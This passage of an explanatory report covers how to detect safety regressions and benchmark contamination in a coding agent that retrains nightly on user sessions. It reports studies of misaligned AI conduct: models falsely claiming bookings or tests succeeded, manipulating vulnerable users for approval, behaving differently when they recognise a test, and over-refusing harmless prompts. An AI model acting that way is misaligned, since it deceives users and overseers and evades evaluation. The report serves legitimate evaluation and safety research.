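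- the random seeds
- the type of hardware and the software versions

A chain of such records going back to January's checkpoint also lets the company replay one month with a single change, such as reordering the batches or leaving one out. If June's checkpoint is worse at migrations, the company can rebuild it without the night of training it suspects caused the decline.

Retraining from a complete record may still not reproduce the same weights. Li, Mao and colleagues found that, on their hardware, adapter training gave identical results each time, while training all the weights did not. But Yan, Jie and colleagues also used adapters, and the results of their four repeated runs differed. The company should rebuild one or two checkpoints to measure how much the scores change, and treat any smaller difference between its copies as possible noise.

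It should also keep the checkpoints themselves. Privacy rules may force it to delete old sessions, and it then can't rebuild the checkpoints trained on them. If the rules let it keep the saved weights, it can still test them.

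## Detecting the loss of safe behaviour

The comparisons above measure how well the coding agent does its work. The agent could improve on every one of them while becoming willing to write malware, since engineers don't ask for malware and the probe set contains only bugs and migrations. The company needs separate tests to detect a safety regression, meaning a fall in safe behaviour after an update.

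Training can make an agent less safe even if it doesn't target safe behaviour. An agent can forget to refuse just as it can forget a skill, because its refusals share weights with its coding and ordinary work sessions contain few harmful requests from which it could relearn to refuse. Refusals may also be unusually easy to weaken. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites earlier findings that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so that the model opens with a refusal phrase. If that is right, training the agent to start every answer with a patch could weaken its refusals even if the training data contains no unsafe examples.

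User feedback can worsen the loss of safe behaviour. An engineer who wants a failing security check switched off may give the agent a thumbs-down for refusing and a thumbs-up for complying, and the nightly job then trains the agent on both ratings.

### What to measure

The usual measure of harmful compliance is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, normally according to a second model that acts as judge. It isn't simply the opposite of the refusal rate. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, asked a coding agent for harmful programs before and after it built up a memory of past work. Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, but attack success rose only from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor did the harm. (The agent's weights never changed, so this particular drop is a warning about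 memory.)

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the company also has to measure needless refusals. This requires harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a stuck process.

An agent with tools can do damage that nobody asked for, such as deleting a branch or copying a password into a public log. One of the benchmarks that Shao and colleagues used measures how often an agent sets out to do something unsafe and, separately, how often it succeeds. The distinction matters because an update that only makes the agent more competent can increase how often it succeeds without changing how often it tries.

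To test for flattery, an evaluator can show the agent the same flawed design twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts. Manipulation is harder to test for, since an agent may manipulate only certain users, and the evaluator may not be one of them.

The last measure is leakage of memorised user data. Sessions may contain passwords or customer records, and the nightly job trains on them. The company can generate 1,000 fake access keys, plant one in a session and keep the other 999 out of training. After the update, it gives the agent the text that preceded the planted key and compares the probabilities the agent assigns to all 1,000 keys. If the agent has not memorised the planted key, that key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Ranking first is good evidence of memorisation, even if the agent never writes the key out. The company needs a separate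 test to find out whether a user could get the agent to reveal it.

### Damage from harmless training data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary, harmless data could weaken its refusals, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could compromise its safety.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of safe behaviour as catastrophic forgetting and try the standard remedies for it. They first gave LLaMA2-7B, a small open model, safety training on 10,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that sounded dangerous. They then trained a LoRA adapter on one harmless task, either school maths or Python programming.

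| After training (%) | Maths: attack success | Maths: score | Code: attack success | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

Dark Experience Replay stores some harmful prompts along with the safe model's raw scores for each possible next token, and penalises the new model for departing from those scores. It almost eliminated the damage, but lowered the maths score by 2.8 points and the code score by 1.8 points, which is only three problems on the 164-problem code test. Elastic weight consolidation left most of the harm from maths training in place and cut the code score by more than half.

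Replay has a less visible drawback, which is that the model refuses more harmless prompts. In a harder version of the experiment, a tenth of the training examples were harmful. After maths training, the model with replay refused 14.4% of harmless prompts, against 1.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. With Learning without Forgetting, which keeps the model's internal activity on the new task close to the safe model's, the model refused 3.0% and was almost as safe as with replay. But when the harmful share rose to a fifth, the attack success rate rose to 55.6% with Learning without Forgetting and stayed at 3.5% with replay. A company that can't be sure what is in its logs should probably use replay and accept some needless refusals.

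### Whether harm accumulates

Alssum and colleagues tested a single round of training, but the nightly agent goes through hundreds. Guo and colleagues came closer to the agent's situation by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and programming in turn, with 5,000 harmless examples per subject. They later added finance and science. Their safety score averages the refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts, a truthfulness score, and 100 minus a bias score.

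| Safety score | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The harm builds up, and mixing safety examples into each stage slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The order of the first three subjects hardly mattered, with ordinary LoRA finishing between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six orders.

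The score averages refusals, truthfulness and bias, which makes it hard to tell how much of the fall came from lost refusals. Refusals make up a third of the score, so losing all of them could lower it by at most 33 points. It fell by 66.5, so at least about half of the fall came from truthfulness and bias. The company should track each measure separately.

SafeAnchor uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the adapter's weights that matter most for safe answers, and removes most of each update along those directions. A strict version removes all of it. For example, if an update would change one weight by 3 and another by 4, and only the first matters for safety, the strict version changes only the second. After training on each subject, the method measures the refusal rate on 200 harmful prompts and runs extra safety training if the rate is more than 5% below the original model's.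 After three subjects, SafeAnchor's average score on the subjects themselves was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for ordinary LoRA, so the protection lowered performance by 1.3 points.

Other methods need no safety examples. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied which harmless examples weaken a model's safety when it is trained on them. For each example, they computed the size of the gradient, which is roughly how strongly the example changes the weights. Training on the 20% of examples with the largest gradients weakened safety most, and also moved the model's answers closer to those of the version from before safety training. Bach and colleagues suggest that such examples partly reverse the safety training.

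Their method keeps the fifth of each batch with gradients closest to the median. They trained three models on general instructions, maths, medicine and reading comprehension in turn, and averaged the results over the stages:

| (%) | Attack success: all data | Attack success: random fifth | Attack success: selected fifth | Skill: all data | Skill: selected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
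| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 54.2 | 58.1 |

The results for the random fifth show that training on less data explains some of the improvement, but not most of it. Average skill barely fell, although training took about 50% longer. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients made the models safer still, but lowered skill by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with the median choice.

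The examples with large gradients mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, where the model would normally have written much more. A result from Alssum and colleagues doesn't fit this explanation well. Their third task, labelling film reviews as positive or negative, has about the shortest answers possible, yet it did the least damage, with an attack success rate of 6.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Perhaps a model trained on this task also answers harmful prompts with a label, which a judge would count as safe.

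Bach and colleagues report averages over stages, so their results can't show a steady build-up. The results suggest, though, that the order of the stages can matter more than Guo and colleagues found. With a random fifth of the data, Llama's attack success was 31.9% in the main order but 7.8% when medicine came before maths. Bach and colleagues' models scored around 40% on the truthfulness benchmark that SafeAnchor's score includes, whereas SafeAnchor's starting average of 91.4 is only possible if truthfulness was at least 74. Different scoring rules might explain the gap, but it is a reason to trust the direction of SafeAnchor's trend more than its exact values.

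So harm can accumulate over several large rounds of training. One of SafeAnchor's subjects has as many examples as 100 working days of tickets, at 50 tickets a day. These experiments don't show whether hundreds of small updates do as much damage as a few large ones.

### Agents that generate their own training

Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks they set themselves. In one method, Absolute Zero, a single model alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them. Every model they tested was less safe after this kind of training, although the invented problems contained nothing explicitly harmful.

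They then repeated the training for 200 steps with two models of 7 billion weights and checked safety every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually, and no single step accounted for the decline. By contrast, the safety of an agent that learned through memory stayed stable for 50 rounds of simulated customer service, then collapsed after the agent granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating for it. A company could trace a failure like that to one session, but a gradual decline caused by weight updates would be much harder to trace.

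Some of these models were base models, without the usual training as assistants, so the size of the decline may not carry over to a commercial agent. SEAgent, a computer-use agent that chose its own practice tasks based on its recent failures, is a closer match. It refused harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing sites before training, but did neither afterwards.

Safety training afterwards only partly repaired the damage. A short round raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

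### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which none of the safety experiments described so far did. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, another model supplied their ratings, and the ratings determined the next update. The nightly coding agent has much the same training loop.

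In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and rated the model badly if it reported it. Within a few rounds, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A coding agent would show the same behaviour if it said that tests had passed when it never ran them.

In another setting, users talked about harmful urges, such as wanting to start using drugs again. Most users rated sensible advice highly, but a small group, whose profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings when it encouraged their urges. Even when this group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

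Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Their prompts include no users from the vulnerable group, so nothing triggered the behaviour. Reading real conversations isn't reliable either. If 2% of conversations come from the vulnerable group, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a $0.98^{50}$, or 36%, chance of seeing none of them.

A better test gives the agent the same request from two users who differ in one respect. The coding company could write profiles of a junior engineer who accepts every patch and a senior engineer who reruns the tests, then compare how often the agent makes false claims to each.

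Williams and colleagues had little success preventing the behaviour. Safety examples barely reduced it in the drug-use setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. They did improve the model's test results, which is arguably worse than having no effect. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking.

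The users were simulated, and some of their ratings were deliberately unrealistic, so the experiment doesn't show how common this would be in practice. But the effect also appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion weights. There is also some evidence from real people. In a study from the same year, Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings could teach models to convince the raters that wrong answers were right. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because it flattered users. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, an agent trained on polite thanks for failed work, which is a milder form of the same problem.

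### Looking inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction in these activations. The model refuses when a harmful prompt moves the activations far enough in that direction. An evaluator with access to the weights can therefore measure how far harmful prompts still move the activations in that direction, without waiting for the model to give a harmful answer.

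Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, use a small set of refusal directions instead of one. If $h$ is the vector of activations and the columns of $B$ are the refusal directions, at right angles and of length 1, their alignment measure works out as

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\lVert B^{\top} h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

It is 1 if the activations lie entirely within the refusal directions and 0 if they have no component there. With two activations, 3 and 4, and the first as the only refusal direction, alignment is 3/5, or 0.6. Asif and Amiri tracked it in Llama 3.1 8B during training that apparently used ten harmful examples:

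| Training steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Attack success (%) | 7 | 11 | 17 | 23 | 31 | 41 |

Alignment and attack success changed together, including in a second run with a protective method, where an alignment of 0.85 again went with attack success of 11%. But this doesn't show that alignment gives earlier warning than attack success, because both had already changed by the first check.

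A change in alignment might take fewer prompts to detect than a change in attack success. On 100 prompts, a rise in attack success from 7% to 11% is about one standard error, so an evaluator could easily dismiss it as noise. Alignment is graded for every prompt instead of scored yes or no, and an average of graded values can reveal a small shift with fewer prompts. Evaluators would have to measure how much alignment varies between harmless updates to know whether this works.

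Low alignment with the original refusal directions can also be a false alarm. Training may rotate these directions, so that the model still refuses but through a different pattern of activations. Asif and Amiri found such rotation, so it makes sense to recompute the directions in the new checkpoint before concluding that refusal has weakened. The measure also doesn't detect lying about a booking, which involves no refusal.

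Their protective method penalises training for changing activations along the refusal directions. After harmless training on maths, medicine or general instructions, it kept Llama's attack success rate at 3.5% to 5.5%, compared with 33% to 39.5% for ordinary LoRA, and lowered skill by 1.7 to 2.3 points. A company that trains this way should not also rely on alignment as its main warning sign, because the training would directly suppress that sign whether or not the model still behaved safely.

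### How many prompts a test needs

A well-trained agent rarely fails a safety test, and rare failures are expensive to count. Suppose the company's anchor checkpoint, from January, complies with 0.5% of harmful prompts, and the company wants to know if a later checkpoint has reached 1%. The number of prompts needed for each checkpoint is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.014875}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}700$$

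Here $p_1$ is 0.005 and $p_2$ is 0.01. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling, which is called its power. The company would expect about 24 failures from one checkpoint and 47 from the other. With 200 prompts, as in SafeAnchor's check, it would expect one failure and two.

The company can reduce the number of prompts needed by testing the anchor once on a very large set, so that its failure rate is known almost exactly. Each later checkpoint then needs only about 2,000 prompts. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous night's would be impractical. If the failure rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a night, it doubles in 50 nights, but detecting one night's change would take nearly 8 million prompts per checkpoint.

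If the company tests every night, 250 working nights a year at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 12 false alarms on each measure, even if nothing changed. It could run a second, fresh set of prompts whenever the first raises an alarm. A stricter threshold also works, but lowering the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 increases the original comparison from 4,700 prompts to about 10,000.

These figures assume independent prompts, and 4,700 rewordings of the same 50 requests contain much less information than 4,700 separate requests. They also assume an accurate judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a true failure rate of 0.5% looks like about 1.5%, so a person should read every flagged answer.

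Prompts that the anchor sometimes fails may be more practical for a nightly check, because telling a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes only about 200 prompts. The result is a poor estimate of how often the agent fails in ordinary use, but it can show that the agent's behaviour has changed.

### Agents that recognise a test

Adding more safety prompts won't help detect a loss of safe behaviour if the agent behaves differently when it is being tested. A typical safety prompt is a single blunt request, while a real ticket comes with a repository, a history and a named engineer. A model that notices the difference may be more careful with the safety prompt. Nightly training could widen the gap between its behaviour in tests and in real work, because it rewards compliance only in settings that look like real work.

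Williams and colleagues trained a model whose behaviour depended on small cues in the prompt. It had learned to tell users apart rather than to recognise tests, but the result for an evaluator is the same, because the model scores well in tests and behaves badly in use.

The company can look for this by making the same harmful request in two ways, once as a bare prompt and once inside a copy of a real ticket. Suppose the January agent complies with 1% of the bare prompts and 3% of the disguised ones, and the June agent with 1% and 9%. Compliance with the bare prompts hasn't changed, but the gap between the two rates has grown from 2 points to 8. Some gap is natural because a harmful request is harder to spot in the middle of a long task, but that was equally true in January, so the increase suggests that training changed something. The agent may now recognise the bare prompts as tests, or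 it may pay less attention to danger while it works, and either would need fixing.

A mention of being tested in the agent's written reasoning may help to decide between the two, but the absence of one proves little. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models reason before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

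## Test questions that return as training data

A probe set is only useful while it stays out of training, which is hard to guarantee for an agent that trains on its own sessions. Suppose an engineer at the coding company wants to check Monday's checkpoint, and runs some probe items through the interface that everyone uses for tickets:

1. The agent attempts the items.
2. The product logs the session like any other.
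3. The filter that chooses training data keeps the session, because it contains a clear task and a clear result.
4. The nightly job trains on it, and Tuesday's checkpoint does better on those items.

The leak is worse if the session also contains the answer. An engineer might paste in the reference patch after a failed attempt to see whether the agent can explain its mistake. A grader's message such as "expected 1,204 rows, got 1,198" also reveals part of the answer. With GRPO, a pass-or-fail verdict can be enough to teach the agent the answer, since training makes the attempts that passed more likely.

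Users can also bring in test items without the company knowing. Someone trying out the agent might paste in a problem from a public benchmark that the company later uses to compare checkpoints. The agent might also find an answer itself. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes test environments whose version history still contained the developers' fix. If an agent copies the fix and the nightly job trains on that session, later checkpoints may be able to reproduce the fix without looking it up.

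### Benchmarks sent to commercial chatbots

In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this route, which they call indirect data leaking. They found 212 relevant papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the models' first year. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website but not, from March 2023, on data sent through its API (the interface that programs use). Balloccu and colleagues therefore counted the benchmark items that researchers had sent through the website.

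In 90 of the papers, or 42%, researchers used the ChatGPT website. They sent it about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets, including nearly all of the items in just over half of the datasets. Some researchers included the correct answers, either as worked examples or because they were using ChatGPT as a grader. Some of the datasets had never been published, so OpenAI may have been the only outside organisation with a copy.

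These figures show what OpenAI could have trained on, but not whether it did or whether any score changed. The total may be too high, because Balloccu and colleagues assumed that a paper had used the whole dataset if it didn't mention sampling, but it also leaves out tests that nobody published.

Providers' current terms still leave this route open, mainly through personal accounts:

- OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, allows training on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. It excludes temporary chats, and by default it also excludes business products and the API.
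- GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on sessions from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of its coding assistant, Copilot, unless the user opts out. The data includes suggestions that the user accepted or modified. Business and Enterprise plans are exempt.
- Anthropic may train on consumer chats and coding sessions if the user allows it, and keeps that data for five years.
- Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows training on code, prompts and editor actions when the user turns off Privacy Mode.

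An evaluator can also share test data deliberately. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, API customers who agree to share their evaluations get up to seven free runs a week, and OpenAI may use the shared data to inform training. When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, so a tester who rates answers in the product may be submitting the test items as feedback without realizing it.

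### Training on leaderboard traffic

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people type any prompt they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Providers receive the prompts sent to their own models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. Old prompts help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025.

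To measure the effect of this data, they trained three copies of a model with 7 billion weights, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena. Another model judged each copy's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

| Arena share of training data | ArenaHard win rate (%) | MMLU (%) |
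|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled while academic knowledge stayed about the same. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set judged by a machine rather than by human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. That's a fair objection. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's, but a correlation across existing models might not hold for a model trained to do well on one of the two.

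LMArena also argues that fresh votes quickly remove the advantage a provider gets from privately testing many versions and releasing the best. But they wouldn't remove an advantage from training on Arena prompts, because next month's prompts come from much the same users. Both sides have an interest in the argument, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters models on it.

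The experiment doesn't show that the models memorised any answers. They may have learned what Arena users tend to ask and what kind of answer the judge prefers. A model can gain this familiarity with a test's format and style without seeing any of the test items.

Tests built from user traffic are especially likely to end up in training data. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), for example, describes a benchmark made from 200 of the hardest prompts in Arena conversations. If the coding company makes probe items from old tickets, it has to remove those tickets, and any sessions that discuss them, from its training logs.

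### Finding leaked items

The coding company can search its own training data, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually can't do. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models, gives a matching rule. A token in a test item counts as matched if it belongs to a run of eight tokens that also appears in a training example. If more than half of the item's tokens match the same example, the two count as overlapping. Suppose a probe item has 40 tokens and a session repeats 25 of them in a row. The match is 62.5%, so the company would remove the session. But if someone had changed every eighth token, no run of eight would remain and the match would be zero.

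*Tulu 3* also tried comparing texts by meaning but couldn't reliably distinguish a paraphrase from a different question on the same subject. Using the eight-token rule, it removed 5.4% of a collection of real GPT-4 conversations because they overlapped with safety tests. Users may have pasted in test prompts, or test writers may have borrowed from real conversations.

Filters can also fail because of ordinary errors. The first version of the filter for *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model, missed one benchmark because of a preprocessing fault and mishandled another that pairs short questions with a passage. The company can test its own filter by planting probe items in the logs and checking whether the filter catches them. Even a working filter leaves related material behind, such as the paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of the questions that *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented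 Education* (2026) lists.

A marker string makes exact copies easier to find. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that a benchmark's designers can include a unique string so that developers can filter out any page containing it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has probably trained on the benchmark. The coding company should attach the marker to the log entry and keep it out of the prompt, where it would reveal to the agent that it was being tested. But a marker doesn't help when a user copies only the question.

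Memorisation tests usually give the model the start of a test item and check whether it completes the rest word for word. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used a stricter version, giving four base models a test question and letting them keep writing after they had answered it. Some went on to write other questions from the same test, with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, with their reference solutions. It also reproduced a typing error in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the problems.

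The same paper checked whether models mention rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. One task asks an agent to harmonise a tune for four voices without specifying how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers had Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. In normal work, it mentioned apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, so some may be wrong. The results don't show how the material got into training. It may well have come from public copies rather than user sessions.

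A negative result on a memorisation test is weak evidence that an agent has not trained on the test questions. Balloccu and colleagues note that such tests detect only extreme memorisation, and that some products block answers that closely match their training data. An agent that trained once on a test question may do better on it without being able to recite it.

Evaluators can also reword or alter the items and see whether the score falls. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on 89 coding tasks fell from 83.8% to 68.0% when the requirements or starting code changed. But the altered tasks may be harder. The coding company can check this by giving both versions to its January checkpoint, which can't have learned from anything that leaked later.

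### How much of a score comes from exposure

Finding a leak doesn't tell the company how much it affected the score. Suppose a log search shows that some probe items leaked between January and June, while other items of the same kind never left the test machine:

| Score (%) | January | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed items | 60 | 72 | +12 |
| Fresh items | 58 | 63 | +5 |

The agent improved by 5 points on items it couldn't have seen. Exposure would then account for about 7 of the 12 points on the exposed items:

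$$(72-60)-(63-58)=7$$

Comparing only the June scores would put the effect of exposure at 9 points instead of 7, because the exposed items were already 2 points easier in January. If 40% of the probe set leaked, the overall score on it is about 2.8 points too high.

The calculation assumes that scores on the leaked items would also have risen by 5 points without the leak. Similar January scores don't guarantee this. Engineers tend to paste in problems related to their current work, and the agent gets more practice at that work, so some real improvement could look like an effect of the leak. The calculation could also understate the leak's effect. If training on the leaked items helped the agent with the fresh ones, the 5 points include part of that effect.

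The estimate is also noisy. If there are 500 items of each kind, and a fifth of each kind switch between passing and failing, the 7-point estimate has a standard error of about 2.8 points. With 100 items of each kind, the standard error is about 6.2 points, too large to tell the effect from zero.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tests every item both as exposed and as fresh, so that differences between the two sets of items can't affect the comparison. It uses 2,048 invented programming tasks, each with four possible values to insert. The right value is given only in a private record, so a model that hasn't seen the record can only guess. One adapter trained on the records for half the tasks and a second trained on the records for the other half, so each task had one score from an adapter that had seen its record and one from an adapter that hadn't.

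Exposure to test questions during training raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points across two models and two kinds of programming task. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when the tasks were reworded, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when they had a different data layout or programming interface. An agent's score can therefore hold up under rewording even when part of it comes from leaked test questions.

The size of these effects is a poor guide to the coding agent, because skill was no help on the tasks and training repeated each record 32 times. But the company could use the same design by randomly splitting some retired probe items in half, running each half through the nightly job on a separate throwaway copy, and testing both copies on all the items. That would show how much one leaked session raises scores under its own update rule.

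A harsher correction is to mark every leaked item as wrong. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did this on 20 benchmarks, and ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. Its HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.7. The corrected scores are best read as lower limits, because the model could probably have solved some of the leaked problems without having seen them.

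An agent's score can rise because it has become familiar with the test format. Comparing exposed with fresh items doesn't detect this, since both use the same format. The company can test for it by rewriting some fresh items in the style of ordinary tickets. If the agent has gained 5 points since January on fresh items in the usual test format but only 2 on the rewritten ones, about 3 points came from familiarity with the format.

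### Keeping test items out of training

The simplest protection is to run the tests where nothing is logged for training. The coding company can load each checkpoint on a separate machine whose sessions never enter the training logs. An outside evaluator can use an API whose terms exclude training. However, the test may then no longer match the product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) examines this problem on nine benchmarks. The company would have to keep the test machine's set-up the same as the product's, as it does for the frozen twin.

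A private test server also hides the questions from the people who train the model, who submit a checkpoint and get back only a score. But this means they can't read the failures to find out whether the agent lost a skill or just got the format wrong. If the provider won't hand over the weights, the server's operator has to send the questions to the provider's machines and trust the provider not to keep them. Repeated scoring also leaks a little information about the test, because developers can keep whichever changes raise the score.

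Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set blocks only one of five routes, the one in which the item itself gets into training. The agent can still train on the item's source material, train on a later event that reveals the answer, know the general pattern well enough to skip the intended reasoning, or find the answer during the test. For the coding company, a private probe item about a bug is little use if engineers spent an afternoon discussing that bug with the agent.

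Using each test item only once avoids repeated exposure but requires many items. A monthly safety test with 2,000 prompts would use up 24,000 a year. Measuring forgetting also requires an older checkpoint's score on the same item, which the company can get by running every checkpoint it wants to compare before retiring the item.

The company could instead leave one team's sessions out of training and use that team's tickets as the test. These tickets are realistic and nobody has to write them specially, but the team gets an agent that never learns from its work. If the team files 5 of the company's 50 daily tickets, collecting 1,000 test tickets takes 200 working days. Test content can also still reach training, because colleagues on other teams may ask the agent about the same bug.

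*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) proposes publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but can't usefully learn from. This might help with public benchmarks, but it would help less if a user pasted in an ordinary, readable copy of a question.

### Linking tests from different months

Tickets that arrive after a checkpoint's last training data can't have been in that data. Score-then-update relies on this every day, and self-refreshing benchmarks do the same with public material. The disadvantage is that checkpoints from different months get different tests. A checkpoint trained to the end of March can be tested on April's tickets, but one trained to the end of June needs July's.

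Suppose the company also gives both checkpoints the same 200 private items:

| Score (%) | New tickets | Shared items |
|---|---|---|
| March checkpoint, tested in April | 64 | 60 |
| June checkpoint, tested in July | 61 | 66 |

The June checkpoint appears to be 3 points worse on new tickets, but it is 6 points better on the shared items. If that improvement applies to tickets too, the June checkpoint would have scored 70% on tickets as hard as April's. It scored 61% on July's, which would mean July's tickets were about 9 points harder.

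This works only if the shared items measure the same skills as the tickets and stay secret. If they leak, the company will mistake the effect of the leak for progress and conclude that the new tickets were harder than they were. The link is also imprecise. If a fifth of the 200 items change between passing and failing, the 6-point improvement has a standard error of about 3 points. Linking January to December through eleven pairs of neighbouring months, each with its own shared items, would raise the standard error to about 10 points.

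Where possible, it's better to run the saved March checkpoint on July's tickets as a frozen baseline. Testing the June checkpoint on April's tickets would be unfair, because it has already trained on them.

Old models don't always remain available. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had quietly stopped, or nearly stopped, showing 205 of its 243 public models to users. The leaderboard's rating method can rank two models that were never compared directly if both were compared with the same other models, but it assumes that the kind of task stays the same. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through while the tasks were changing altered the final ranking.

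### Learning the job or learning the test

Some of what looks like contamination is learning that the company wants. If the same server fault comes back every month, the agent should remember the fix. Angulo and colleagues count earlier access to information as contamination only if it lets a system reach its score without the ability that the score is supposed to measure. By that criterion, remembering the fix is acceptable if the company claims that its agent handles recurring faults, but not if it claims that the agent can diagnose unfamiliar ones.

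The company can report these abilities separately. Suppose that since January the agent has gained 15 points on repeats of old tickets, 6 on new tickets in familiar code and 1 on tickets from a repository it has never worked in. All three gains may be real, but only the last is evidence that the agent has become a better programmer in general. By the same reasoning, training on Arena conversations could be sensible for a company whose customers resemble Arena users.

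It's harder to tell whether the agent has learned how the company's code works or has just memorised a patch. One test is to change an old ticket so that its original patch is wrong, for example by asking for prices rounded up instead of to the nearest cent. An agent that understands the code should adapt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) that made this kind of change to tasks whose hidden rules Kimi K3.1 had recalled. Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rules even when the tasks' own files contradicted them.

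## Testing updates before and after release in live products

At the coding company, somebody has to decide each morning whether the engineers get the new checkpoint. Test scores inform that decision, but a release also needs a trial with real users and a way back if something goes wrong. Monday's update might go through these stages:

1. A filter removes passwords, probe items and doubtful approvals from Monday's sessions, and a program turns the engineers' reactions into rewards.
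2. The nightly job trains on the remaining sessions and saves a new checkpoint.
3. The company runs the release test, which a checkpoint must pass before any engineer uses it.
4. A few randomly chosen teams use the new checkpoint while the others stay on the old one.
5. If the trial goes well, everyone gets the new checkpoint.
6. The company keeps watching, and returns to an earlier checkpoint if it finds a serious fault.

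### How Cursor updated Composer

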